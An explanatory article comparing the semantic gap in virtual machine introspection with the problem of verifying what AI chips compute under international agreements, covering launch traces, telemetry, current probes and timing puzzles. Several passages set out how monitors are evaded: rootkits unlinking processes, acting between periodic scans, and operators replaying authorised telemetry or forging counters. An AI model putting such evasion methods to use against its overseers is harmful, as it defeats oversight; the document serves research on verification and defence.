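# The semantic gap between hardware observations and records of AI research

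## What the semantic gap is, in virtual machines and in AI clusters

The semantic gap is the difference between what an observer can measure at a low level and the higher-level facts the observer wants to know. The term comes from research on virtual machines, where a security monitor can read every byte of a computer's memory and still be unable to identify the programs running on it. People who want to check what AI companies do with their chips face the same kind of problem. Suppose an accelerator, a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI (usually a graphics processor, or GPU), was busy all night. The power meter recorded a high and fairly steady draw, and a log lists the many millions of small programs the chip ran. Neither record contains the name of a model or the research question the work was meant to answer.

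Interest in the answer comes mostly from proposals for agreements on AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) start from the problem, familiar from arms control, that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot tell whether its rivals are limiting theirs. They consider rules on very large uses of computing power, meaning thousands of AI chips for several months. They argue that the rules could vary a great deal while most of the checking stays the same, because a verifier always has to identify the models, data and code that the operator (whoever runs the hardware) used before testing them. The operator declares what work the hardware does, and the verifier has to establish what ran without taking the operator's word for it.

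On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. According to a passage of the letter quoted in Fortune (2026), the world lacks such tools today. The blogger thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and read it as a request to prepare for later coordination, not a demand to slow down now.

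How much a verifier would need to know depends on what "pacing" means. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the most representative version so far as restricting companies' inputs or methods, for instance by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. A verifier could check a limit on computing power by counting chips and the hours they ran. A limit on automated research is much harder to check, because the verifier must also learn what the chips were doing and whether people or AI initiated the work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. If it became necessary, they would want incentives for companies to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits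 of existing AI. To check compliance, a verifier would need to make an even finer distinction, between lines of research for which chips may draw the same power.

### Where the term comes from

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. A layer called a hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, divides one physical machine among several guests, each with an operating system that runs as though it had the hardware to itself. *When Virtual Is Better Than Real* (Chen and Noble, 2001) proposed moving everyday operating systems into virtual machines so that security services could run in the layer underneath. An intruder who takes over an operating system can switch off its logging, but will find it much harder to reach the layer below. That layer is also much smaller than an operating system. *SoK*, a 2014 survey of the field by Jain, Baig and colleagues, counted about 0.5 million lines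 of code in the Xen hypervisor and 12 million in the Linux kernel. The public record of vulnerabilities since 2006 held 24 entries for Xen and 903 for Linux.

Files, users and processes are abstractions of the guest operating system, so a service moved beneath it has to work without them. Chen and Noble called this the semantic gap. Their example was a service that checks whether anyone has tampered with a file system. The hypervisor handles transfers of disk blocks, and the service cannot determine which file a block belongs to unless it knows how the guest lays out files on disk.

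Recording everything does not close the gap. They proposed logging every outside input to a virtual machine, with its exact timing, so that an administrator could later replay the whole execution. Logging does not require knowing what a file is, but analysing the replay does, so the problem is only postponed. They also suggested a detector that flags when a guest reads the disk blocks that hold passwords and then keeps the processor very busy, which might mean that an intruder is cracking the passwords. That inference depends on knowing beforehand what those blocks contain. Without that knowledge, the activity is just a disk read followed by some computing, like most of what computers do.

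Two years later, Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* introduced the term virtual machine introspection (VMI) for inspecting a virtual machine from outside to analyse the software inside it. Their prototype, Livewire, had a component dedicated to crossing the gap. It took memory pages and processor registers as input and worked out, for example, which processes were running or which of them held a certain type of network connection. They built the component from an existing tool for analysing crashed Linux systems, and it got its information about the guest from the debugging information that came with the guest's operating-system kernel.

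One of Livewire's simpler checks shows how much depends on that knowledge. It searched all of memory for byte strings typical of known attack tools. It found every tool for which it had a string, and often found one before anybody had run it, because the bytes were in a disk buffer or in the memory of the program downloading them. It also raised false alarms at first. The string "adore", the name of one such tool, works well enough in a search of files but turns up too easily in a search of all memory. A match established that certain bytes were present, but further information was needed to tell whether they were a running program, a stored file or a stray word.

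### Listing processes from raw memory

The standard example in this literature is listing a machine's running processes. Any user inside the machine can do this in a second, with the `ps` command on Unix or the Task Manager on Windows. Jain and colleagues describe how a monitor does it from outside.

Linux keeps a record for each process, called a process descriptor, in a format named `task_struct`. The list of descriptors has a fixed starting point, `init_task`, whose address the monitor can look up among the symbols of the operating-system kernel. The monitor also needs the processor register that holds the root of the tables for translating the guest's addresses into physical ones. The bytes at `init_task` have no labels, so the monitor interprets them using the record's definition in the Linux source code. In version 3.10, this definition has more than 50 fields, each at a set distance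 from the start of the record. If it puts the process number at byte 1,000, say, and gives it four bytes, the monitor reads bytes 1,000 to 1,003 as a whole number. Another field holds a pointer, the address of the next descriptor. The monitor reads that descriptor in the same way and continues until it has gone round the whole list.

Even when nobody has tampered with the guest, a monitor can misread its memory. A new version of Linux appears every two or three months, and a new version or a different compiler may rearrange the fields. A monitor with an outdated definition will then read the wrong four bytes, which may well form a believable process ID.

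Linux tracks processes in both a linked list, which it uses to list them, and a tree, which it uses to schedule them on the processor. A rootkit (malicious software that hides inside an operating system) can remove its own process from the list but leave it in the tree, so the process keeps running. A monitor that follows the list will report no intruder, even though it performs each step correctly.

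As a countermeasure, the monitor can scan all of memory for anything that looks like a process descriptor, whether or not the list includes it. It can also compare the address tables the processor is currently using with those the supposed current process ought to have. Garfinkel and Rosenblum built what they called a lie detector, which compared Livewire's outside view with the output of the guest's own `ps`, obtained over a remote connection, and raised an alarm when they differed. It worked well against the rootkits in their tests, all of which could hide processes, but it would miss a process absent from both views.

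The process list is still not certain. A scan that runs while the operating system is updating its records may find them briefly inconsistent and raise a false alarm. A rootkit may also run as a thread inside a legitimate process, so even a complete list of processes would not expose it. The program name in a process descriptor is just another field in memory, and *Introspections on the Semantic Gap* (Jain, Baig and colleagues, 2015) points out that it is difficult to verify that the name matches what the process is running.

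### The weak and the strong gap

By 2014 researchers were using "semantic gap" for two different problems, and Jain and colleagues proposed separate names for them. The weak semantic gap is the engineering problem of building tools that recover processes, files and connections from raw memory when the guest's operating system can be trusted. They considered this problem largely solved. The strong semantic gap is the security problem of recovering the same information when the guest's operating system may be hostile and trying to mislead the monitor. To their knowledge, nobody had solved it. They held that a solution could not assume the guest behaves well while a tool is learning its structures, or rely on conclusions from the guest's source code without checking them against the running system.

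Their main finding is that every existing solution they surveyed assumed, usually without saying so, that the guest operating system was benign. Yet the reason to watch an operating system from outside is that it may be compromised. Every family of technique relies on definitions of the guest's data structures, generally taken from source code or a clean copy of the same operating system, and assumes that the guest keeps to them. A hostile guest can swap two fields in a record, or pad the record with junk, after the tool has learned the original layout. Garfinkel and Rosenblum had already described a similar trick. Some security tools guard the system call table, the list of addresses through which programs request services from the operating system. Attackers left that table untouched and made the operating system use a different one, so the tools kept checking a table that was no longer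 in use.

Periodic scanning is another weak point. One system in the survey took 50 milliseconds to scan memory, and scanned every 5 seconds to keep its overhead at 1%. Software that does its work and cleans up in the 4.95 seconds between scans leaves nothing to find, and a rootkit that can predict the next scan may repair the list just before it.

Sometimes the information a monitor needs is missing from the data it observes. A malicious module in the operating-system kernel can copy data from an application's memory straight into the queue of outgoing network packets, at a point where Linux keeps no record of which process sent what. A single snapshot of memory does not show which process sent the data, so the monitor would have had to observe the copying as it happened.

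The tools are still useful. As Jain and colleagues wrote in the 2015 article, operating systems can be benign in practice, and a monitor that assumes this still detects a good deal. How far to rely on such a monitor depends on who controls the guest.

The distinction carries over fairly directly to AI clusters. An engineer who wants to know why her own company's training job is slow faces a weak semantic gap, while a verifier of an international agreement faces a strong one. Baker and colleagues require verification methods to work even against states determined to conceal a violation. Their list of unsolved research problems includes two semantic-gap problems, though they don't use the term. One is to verify, from the data passing between a cluster's accelerators, that the cluster ran only the work its operator claimed. The other is to predict, from a description of the work and the cluster,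 what physical signature, such as power draw, the work should produce. In 2025 they expected that operators could probably get around verification based on chips, network taps and sensors until there was substantial progress on such problems.

A verifier sees less than a hypervisor, which can read all of the guest's memory. An operator will not agree to that access, because the memory holds its models, data and code, and Baker and colleagues treat protecting these as a condition of any workable scheme. The agreement therefore limits what the verifier can observe. An AI accelerator does far more repetitive work than a general-purpose computer, which partly offsets this disadvantage.

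### What an accelerator does in training and inference

An ordinary processor, the host, controls the GPU. The host runs the researcher's program, which breaks the model's work into GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a program launched on a graphics processor, such as one matrix multiplication, and thousands of threads carry it out in parallel. It is unrelated to the operating-system kernel discussed earlier. Each launch specifies the code to run, the number of threads and the memory addresses of the inputs and outputs. Someone with access to the launches can decode all of this, much as a monitor decodes a process descriptor. But the launches don't show what the numbers at those addresses represent, because the same matrix multiplication can be part of a chatbot, a model of proteins or a physics simulation.

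Matrix multiplication dominates the arithmetic because a neural network consists largely of layers that each multiply an input X by a matrix of parameters W to give an output Y = XW. Training searches for good values of W in steps. In the forward pass, the accelerator runs a batch of examples through the layers in order, stores the intermediate results, and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs were. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to work out how the loss would change with each parameter. If G is the rate of change of the loss with respect to Y, each layer computes XᵀG, which gives the rate of change for its own parameters (the gradient), and GWᵀ, which the previous layer uses in its own calculation. The backward pass therefore takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, which needs only one multiplication per layer.

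Finally, the optimiser step updates the parameters. In its simplest form it replaces W with W − ηXᵀG, where the learning rate η sets the size of the change. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps two running averages for every parameter. The optimiser step involves little arithmetic per parameter but a lot of memory access, because it reads and writes every parameter and its averages. When several accelerators train one model, the simplest arrangement is for each to process a share of the batch and for all of them to average their gradients over the network before updating. The cycle repeats with each new batch, often many thousands of times.

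Inference is the use of a model whose parameters stay fixed. For a language model, it has two phases. In prefill, the accelerator processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together and stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and every new token requires another pass through the model.

Prefill and decode load the hardware differently. When an ordinary model processes a 2,000-token prompt during prefill, the chip fetches each parameter from memory and uses it 2,000 times, once per token. During decode for a single user, it uses each fetched parameter once and then has to fetch them all again for the next token. Prefill therefore tends to keep the arithmetic units busy, while decode leaves them idle as they wait for data from memory. Operators reduce this difference by decoding for many users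 at once, so that each fetched parameter is used for all of them.

Prefill and the forward pass of training are nearly the same computation, and a GPU kernel that appears in one may well appear in the other. The backward pass and the update that follow distinguish training from prefill. Different training runs, however, can produce the same hardware activity. To find the best learning rate, a researcher might start five runs (a run is one execution of a job) that differ only in that rate. All five launch the same GPU kernels in the same order and move the same amount of data. Neither a list of kernel names nor a power meter records the learning rate.

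## Stating the claim and choosing what to measure

The five runs of the learning-rate search look alike, and whether that matters depends on what the verifier has to establish. The verifier can add up the arithmetic a company has used for training by counting all five runs, without knowing how they differ. But to find out whether the company is looking for better ways to train models, the verifier needs to know the difference between the runs.

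A claim about a chip's work can be at any of five levels: that the chip ran a certain operation, that it ran a certain class of workload (training, inference, non-AI computation or idling), that it ran a particular model, that somebody used it for a particular experiment, or that the experiment served a particular research goal.

A draft treaty shows which rules need which level. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. They concede that the political will for this does not exist, but because they wrote the articles out in full, they had to define their terms.

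### What each kind of rule needs

An operation-level record would list each GPU kernel's chip, start and end times, input sizes and number format. This is enough to count arithmetic, since multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn floating-point operations (FLOP). Applying a compute threshold requires such a count. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

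The number of chips and the hours they ran are enough to set an upper limit on computation. Sixteen NVIDIA H100 GPUs, running 8-bit operations at half their peak speed, do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, which is one reason the draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

However, the thresholds apply to each training run separately, so a count of everything the chips did doesn't measure what the rule limits. The draft's definition of a training run includes large searches over hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) that update parameters. Five runs in such a search might each stay below a threshold but exceed it together, and the verifier would have to know that they belong to the same search.

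A record of workload classes would label every stretch of time on every chip. A ban on training but not inference needs these labels, and the draft's chip monitoring starts from them. Each label needs a definition that measurements can test. The draft defines training as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether by gradients or another search or learning method. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, labels a five-second stretch of recording as training if it contains at least one complete optimiser step. These definitions can give different labels, because some runs in Kimpson's training group perform the training computation but discard every update, leaving the model unchanged.

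At the level of models, a record would identify the parameters, for instance by a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data), and state where they came from. Baker and colleagues mention a possible rule requiring developers to test frontier models for how much they would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before wide deployment. The rule would achieve little if a company tested one model and deployed another.

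Even a compute threshold can require this level. The draft sets a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of existing models. A run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would be lawful with approval if it started from random parameters but prohibited if it started from an existing model, even though the chips might do much the same arithmetic in both cases.

A record of an experiment would list its runs, what the researchers varied between them, what they held fixed, and the results they compared. Under the draft, training above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, which includes architectures, optimisers and ways of generating data. The operator has to submit all the training code and data beforehand, and inspectors from both the United States and China have to approve the run in writing. A technique missing from the list would count as evidence of restricted research.

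The definition of restricted research itself goes up to the last level, the goal. It covers four kinds of work:

- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required"
- methods of distributing training that would let it escape monitored facilities, or of evading the thresholds
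- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities. A division of the coalition's technical body would sort restricted research into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research.

This definition depends on what the research would achieve. Suppose the five runs train a small language model. They may be tuning a medical assistant, which the draft encourages, or providing the baseline for a study of a method that would make general-purpose models much cheaper to train, which it restricts. The five traces would be the same in either case. Researchers also rarely know whether a new method is an improvement before the results are in, so a rule about improvements has to specify how to treat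 attempts that fail. The draft leaves such boundaries to the same division.

Scher and colleagues would check the research restrictions mainly through people. They list interviews with researchers, monitoring of where those researchers work, and auditors from the United States and China inside high-risk organisations. With these methods, a verifier can start with the goal of the research instead of inferring it level by level from GPU kernels. They also cover prohibited acts that leave no trace on an accelerator, such as funding or teaching. A small experiment may never run on a monitored chip, since 16 H100s can do a good deal of research in a week. Hardware observations can help check what people say. For example, a record of optimiser steps would contradict a team's claim that its cluster only served existing models.

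Automated research makes the class label less useful, because an AI system that designs experiments is running inference, which most of these rules permit. Scher and colleagues thought it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work such as AI research. In August 2025 they judged that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. Limits on automated research would require the harder kind of verification.

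### Launch traces and performance counters

Software on the host gives the most detailed view of the chip. A launch trace is a log with one entry for each GPU kernel launched. NVIDIA's tools can produce one, and so can PyTorch, a software library many researchers use to write their models. An entry typically holds the kernel's name, the number of threads, and the start and end times to well below a millisecond. PyTorch can add the operation in the researcher's program that caused the launch and the shapes of its inputs. The tool logs each event as it happens instead of sampling at a set rate. Logging slows the program, and both the slowdown and the size of the log grow with the number of launches and the detail requested.

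A launch trace is closer to the researcher's program than any electrical measurement, but it normally omits the values of the parameters and data. The operator also controls the software that produces the trace, and can delete entries or submit a trace from another job.

Ordinary engineering makes traces harder to read even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by the parameters, adds a constant to each result, and sets the negative results to zero. If the GPU runs these three operations separately, the trace has three entries. A compiler can use operator fusion to merge two or all of them into one GPU kernel, so the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. The trace then has fewer entries and memory traffic falls, even though the model is the same. PyTorch's compiler usually builds the new kernel's name from the operations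 it merged, which helps an honest engineer. But the name is only a label, like the program name in a process descriptor, and whoever controls the compiler can change it.

In CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, a graph is a recorded sequence of launches that the host can replay with a single command. Graphs are useful in decode, where each token takes many short GPU kernels and the host may be unable to launch them fast enough. A tool that logs the host's commands will record one launch in place of hundreds. A tool that follows the GPU can still log every kernel, with more overhead, but the link to the researcher's program will be missing because the replay does not run that part of the program again. Graphs also fix the sizes of their inputs, so serving software may pad a batch of 13 requests to a recorded size of 16, and the trace will then contain the 16.

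Hardware performance counters count events as a GPU kernel runs, such as instructions of a given type or bytes fetched from memory. These counts help show whether arithmetic or memory limited the kernel's speed. Collecting detailed readings slows the work considerably. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the overhead of WAVE, a profiler that reads 24 counters per GPU kernel, at 1,200 to 5,300%, which means an hour's work takes between 13 and 54 hours. WAVE was built for debugging GPU kernels and wasn't designed for continuous use, so a purpose-built reader might add much less overhead.

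The other difficulty is that a GPU's counters may not be trustworthy. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write that a host with full privileges can reset, forge or suppress them, and that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its use.

In confidential computing mode, which the H100 supports, the work runs in a protected virtual machine, and data are encrypted as they travel between that machine and the GPU, so the owner of the host cannot read them. The mode is therefore designed to prevent virtual machine introspection. NVIDIA also turns off performance counters in the fully protected mode because they could leak information about the work.

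The same protections could help a verifier if they made the chip's own logs trustworthy. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features of this kind to offer the greatest transparency of any method, but also to have severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust. Monfared and colleagues are more sceptical about present hardware, noting that researchers have already broken such protections cheaply and that NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks and side channels from what the mode defends against.

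### Memory, links and built-in readings

A verifier could examine the data in a chip's memory instead of the instructions. That data includes the model's parameters, so it could settle which model ran. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a secure processor beside the AI chip that saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared workload. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Like periodic memory scans in virtual machines, the processor would miss what happens between snapshots. The operator would also have to be sure that the snapshots never leave the device.

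Chips that train a model together exchange data, and a network tap on the links between them could copy it. The tap has to keep up with the links at full speed, and it misses whatever stays within one chip. Baker and colleagues think some versions could be added to existing hardware, while the strongest would need redesigned equipment next to the chips. Both sides would have to vet the device, because it can read code and data in transit.

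Counting the bytes is less intrusive than reading them, and can still be informative. For a model with 70 billion parameters and two-byte gradients, each training step involves 140 gigabytes of gradients if every accelerator averages its gradients with the others, whereas a token of text takes a few bytes. Scher and Thiergart propose to exploit this difference by limiting the speed of the links. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but an outside connection that is fast enough for text and too slow for gradients. The limit requires no access to code, and they consider it one of the more promising methods, though advances in distributed training could weaken it. The later draft treaty would let the coalition impose such limits, as well as limits on chip speed and number formats. A verifier who finds two workloads hard to tell apart can therefore ask for rules that make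 them differ more.

Telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, takes far less overhead to collect. NVIDIA provides it through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation: utilisation of the GPU and of its memory, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the connection to the host. They sampled these readings once a second and found no measurable slowdown. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, they also compared the reported power with the whole machine's power, measured by a smart plug.

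NVML readings contain no GPU kernel names, parameters or training data. This omission is their main attraction for an operator, but it also limits the claims a verifier can use them to support. One reading a second is also too slow to follow individual training steps that take about a second. Rahman and Tajdari could still use the readings to tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, provided that the values were genuine.

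Whether the hardware readings can be falsified depends on who is hiding something. A customer who rents GPUs controls the program but not the host, so the cloud provider can largely rely on its readings. An operator with its own data centre controls all the software, so Rahman and Tajdari assume extra hardware protection that stops it from disabling the readings, changing them or feeding in synthetic ones. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that without such protection, the operator could replay readings from an authorised job while a hidden one runs. Improving the classifier would not help, because its input would look normal.

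### Measuring the current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp avoid the operator's software by using a side channel, a physical effect of computation that reveals something about the work. They clamped a current probe around the auxiliary power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million samples a second in five-second recordings. Most of the useful variation from AI workloads was below about 20,000 cycles a second. Their classifier did almost as well when they reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 samples a second. Kimpson sampled the same type of GPU about 200,000 times a second and collected 23.4 hours of recordings, long enough to contain changes from one kind of work to another.

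The verifier owns the probe, which does not slow the GPU. But somebody has to install a probe on each GPU that the verifier wants to watch, protect it from tampering, and probably keep inspectors on site. The probe measures only one quantity over time, without the memory readings or temperatures that NVML provides. Operators may still object to a fast probe, because attackers have used physical side channels to recover the architectures and even the weights of neural networks.

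The probe in both studies blocks the steady part of the current, records only its variations, and does not measure voltage. Kimpson states that it therefore measures current, not power. A recording can show that a chip was training, but not how much energy it used, let alone how many operations it performed.

To check a compute threshold, the verifier would have to combine the class labels with a count of chips and hours. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They acknowledge that this argument is not trivial when the labels are imperfect.

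An agreement may not be able to secure probes on individual GPUs. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) assume a meter at the rack or at the supply to the whole facility, taking about ten readings a second. Such a meter records only combined power, so individual GPU kernels can't be distinguished. The total may still show a cycle of about one second, as the chips compute together and then use less power while they exchange gradients. In their simulations, two readings a second were enough, as long as the meter did not average over more than half a second. They used no recordings from a real multi-GPU facility. They warn that the method detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

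### Probes that assume no trusted counters

Monfared and colleagues ask what a verifier could learn if neither the host nor the GPU were trustworthy and there were no external sensor. In their method, a challenger sends the GPU a puzzle based on fresh random numbers, checks the answer, and measures the delay. If other work is using the same part of the chip, the answer should come late. The researchers built four such probes, each aimed at a different part of the hardware.

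The first is a proof-of-work puzzle, as in some cryptocurrencies. The GPU has to find an input whose hash falls below a target, which it can only do by trying one input after another. If each try succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p tries on average, but any single search may be lucky. Search times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the challenger has to average over many puzzles. With 100 puzzles, the average is still uncertain by about 10%. Each try also uses a set amount of memory, one megabyte per thread in the tests, so the puzzle puts load on the memory as well as the processing units.

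The verifiable delay function loads the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. The GPU squares a large number, divides the result by another number, keeps the remainder, and repeats the process on that remainder many times. Each squaring depends on the previous result, so extra hardware cannot speed up a chain of squarings, though a GPU can run many chains in parallel. Running times vary much less than in the proof-of-work puzzle and grow almost in proportion to the number of squarings.

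The matrix puzzle uses the tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI. On an H100, the matrices had 32,768 rows and columns, so one multiplication took about 7 × 10¹³ operations. The challenger can check that AB = C without repeating the multiplication. It chooses a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic. If r consists of zeros and ones and the arithmetic is exact, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one check, and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five checks used in the experiment.

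The residency test checks whether data is still in the GPU's memory. The challenger fills much of that memory with random data, 60 gigabytes in the H100 experiments, and at an unpredictable moment asks for a hash that depends on the data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 measurements, the response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds.

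The probes responded to competing work. On a T4, an older and smaller GPU, the proof-of-work puzzle slowed moderately when it ran beside a language model using 2 gigabytes of memory, and more beside one using 9 gigabytes. In the residency test, a model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the random data out of the H100's memory, which caused a visible delay. The three compute puzzles ran continuously, which raised power use and slowed legitimate work. The residency test hardly affected speed or power, but it occupies the memory it tests.

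A correct answer within the time limit is evidence only that a suitable GPU solved the verifier's puzzle and had capacity to spare. A late answer suggests that other jobs were competing for the chip, but the operator may also have sent the puzzle elsewhere, or the network may have been slow. Monfared and colleagues add a test that can identify the GPU model from small rounding differences. It cannot identify the individual GPU, so an operator with a spare H100 could answer with that one instead. They set no formal thresholds and report no rates of false alarms or missed detections. Because the competing jobs in their tests were language models generating text, the results do not show whether the probes could distinguish training from inference.

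### Signals against levels of claim

The most meaningful signals tend to be those the operator controls or has most reason to withhold, while a verifier's own meter reveals little beyond the workload class. The table shows what each signal could support if the readings are genuine. An entry under "experiment" means that the signal could reveal some differences between runs, but not why somebody compared them.

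| Signal | Control of the reading | Operation | Workload class | Model | Experiment | Research goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel launch trace | Operator's software | Names, sizes, order and times | Yes, if the trace is complete | Clues to the architecture; not the parameters | Differences that change the launches | No |
| Performance counters | Operator's software; off in fully protected confidential computing | Instructions and memory use within a GPU kernel | Yes, in principle | Clues to the kind of model | Differences that change the counts | No |
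| Memory snapshots and contents of links | A device that both sides vet | In part | Yes, in principle | Yes, if the parameters are readable | Code and data that the device captures | No |
| Volume of traffic on links | Verifier's tap, or a limit on the links | No | Training across many chips | No | No | No |
| NVML telemetry | Operator's software, unless hardware protects it | Busy or idle | Yes, in tests | No | No | No |
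| Current at one GPU | Verifier's probe | Phases such as the optimiser step | Yes, in tests | Clues to the architecture, in attacks | No | No |
| Power at the facility | Verifier's meter | No | Synchronous training, in simulation | No | No | No |
| Timing and memory probes | Verifier's clock; operator's GPU | The verifier's own puzzle | Competing load only | No | No | No |

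## Choosing a method of reconstruction

A verifier needs a method for turning its readings into a claim about the work, whichever signal it measures. Jain and colleagues sort the many methods that researchers have tried on virtual machines into five families: hand-written signatures, learned signatures, code placed inside the guest, monitoring tools that run in a second virtual machine, and integrity checks on executable code. A signature is a pattern that identifies one type of record in memory. Each family has a rough counterpart among the methods for AI workloads. The analogy is poor in places, but the virtual machine techniques have been around much longer, and their failures suggest what to check in the newer methods.

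### Hand-written rules

Volatility is a framework for analysing snapshots of a computer's memory. An expert studies an operating system, determines how it lays out a type of record, and writes a tool that finds and decodes those records. Volatility's tools cover running processes, network connections and loaded modules, among other things, and users can add their own. A similar scanner, Ramparser, also checks conditions that a valid record should satisfy, such as a certain pointer never being empty. *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring* (Bauman, Ayoade and Lin, 2015) counted 33 manual systems among 64 published between 2003 and 2014.

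These tools depend on the expert's knowledge of one version of the operating system, and on a guest that is not actively malicious. Gathering that knowledge takes time, and an update can make it obsolete. *Virtuoso* (Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues, 2011) reports that a security company needed 60 hours to reverse engineer the new networking code in Windows Vista.

An engineer can write rules to infer a model's layers from the matrix shapes in a launch trace. Language models generally use the transformer architecture. In a common version with a width of 1,024, each layer multiplies its data by four parameter matrices in turn, of 1,024 × 3,072, 1,024 × 1,024, 1,024 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 1,024. If that sequence occurs eight times in a forward pass, the model probably has eight layers.

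Another rule can detect the backward pass, but not from every multiplication in it. Suppose the input X has n rows, one for each token, and W is the 1,024 × 4,096 matrix. Passing the error G back to the previous layer (GWᵀ) multiplies an n × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 1,024 one, the same shape as the layer's last forward multiplication. The gradient for the parameters (XᵀG) is more distinctive because it multiplies a 1,024 × n matrix by an n × 4,096 one. The number of tokens is the inner dimension, which is never the case when inference multiplies by a parameter matrix.

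These rules go out of date, as Volatility's do. A model with a different attention design has different matrices, and a compiler that merges operations may remove the shapes that a rule relies on. The rules also do not check whether the operator's trace is accurate.

### Signatures learned from examples

*Graph-based Signatures for Kernel Data Structures* (Lin, Rhee and colleagues, 2010) describes SigGraph, which generates signatures automatically from an operating system's source code. Each signature is a graph of the pointers between records. For example, a process descriptor points to other types of record, which contain further pointers. SigGraph's scanner can test whether a graph fits at any address in memory.

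Earlier methods looked for typical values in individual fields. *SigGraph* (Lin, 2011) compared its own method with this older approach, and both found all 88 process descriptors in the test without error. However, the older method had a false-positive rate of 99.91% for the record Linux keeps for each user and missed 28% of the records for one type of network socket, while SigGraph made no errors on either.

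Other tools learn by observing a clean copy of the operating system as it runs. Both kinds have to trust what they learn from. Jain and colleagues point out that a vendor could ship an operating system with a back door, and a tool that learned from that system would accept the back door as normal. They suggest that a monitor could keep learning while the guest runs and look for contradictions between the guest's earlier and later behaviour.

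The counterpart for AI is a classifier trained on labelled traces. In the usual design, as Kimpson describes it, the verifier runs permitted and prohibited work, including any disguised forms it anticipates, on its own chips. It trains the classifier on the resulting signals, then applies it to signals from the operator's chips. This method requires that the same work produce similar signals on both sets of chips and that the training examples cover what the operator will do.

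A classifier has a weaker basis than SigGraph, which analyses the source code that determines how Linux lays out its records. No comparable code defines what training looks like in a current trace, so the classifier learns whatever happened to distinguish its examples. One classifier that Kimpson tried flagged all of the declared prefill as training. The verifier can instead build a monitor that learns only the declared work and flags everything else. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor may accept training as normal, much as it would accept the vendor's back door.

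### Probes inside the observed system

A monitor can avoid decoding raw memory by running inside the guest and using the operating system's own functions. SIM works this way. Its hypervisor gives the monitor a separate address space that the guest's kernel cannot reach, so an intruder who controls the guest cannot alter the monitor.

Bauman and colleagues describe a monitor as a mechanism that compares a system's state with a policy. A hypervisor can protect the mechanism and the policy, but a monitor running inside the guest still gets the state from the guest. A compromised operating system may give it a false list of processes. The monitor also depends on that operating system for processor time.

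In an AI cluster, the equivalent is a logging tool inside the software that researchers use, such as PyTorch or a job scheduler. It could record things no outside sensor can measure, including the learning rate by name, the training data file and the account that started the job. A verifier with these logs could distinguish the five runs of the learning-rate search. But the operator would have to run the instrumented software for all its work and not alter the logs.

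The analogy fails here because SIM's defender controls the hypervisor, whereas in an AI company's own data centre the operator does. Jain and colleagues set out five combinations of trust in which the defender can always rely on at least one of the application, the operating system and the hypervisor, but a verifier can rely on none of them. Any protection would have to come from the hardware, perhaps through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of the code it is running. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that attested monitoring firmware and tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's counters do not yet exist.

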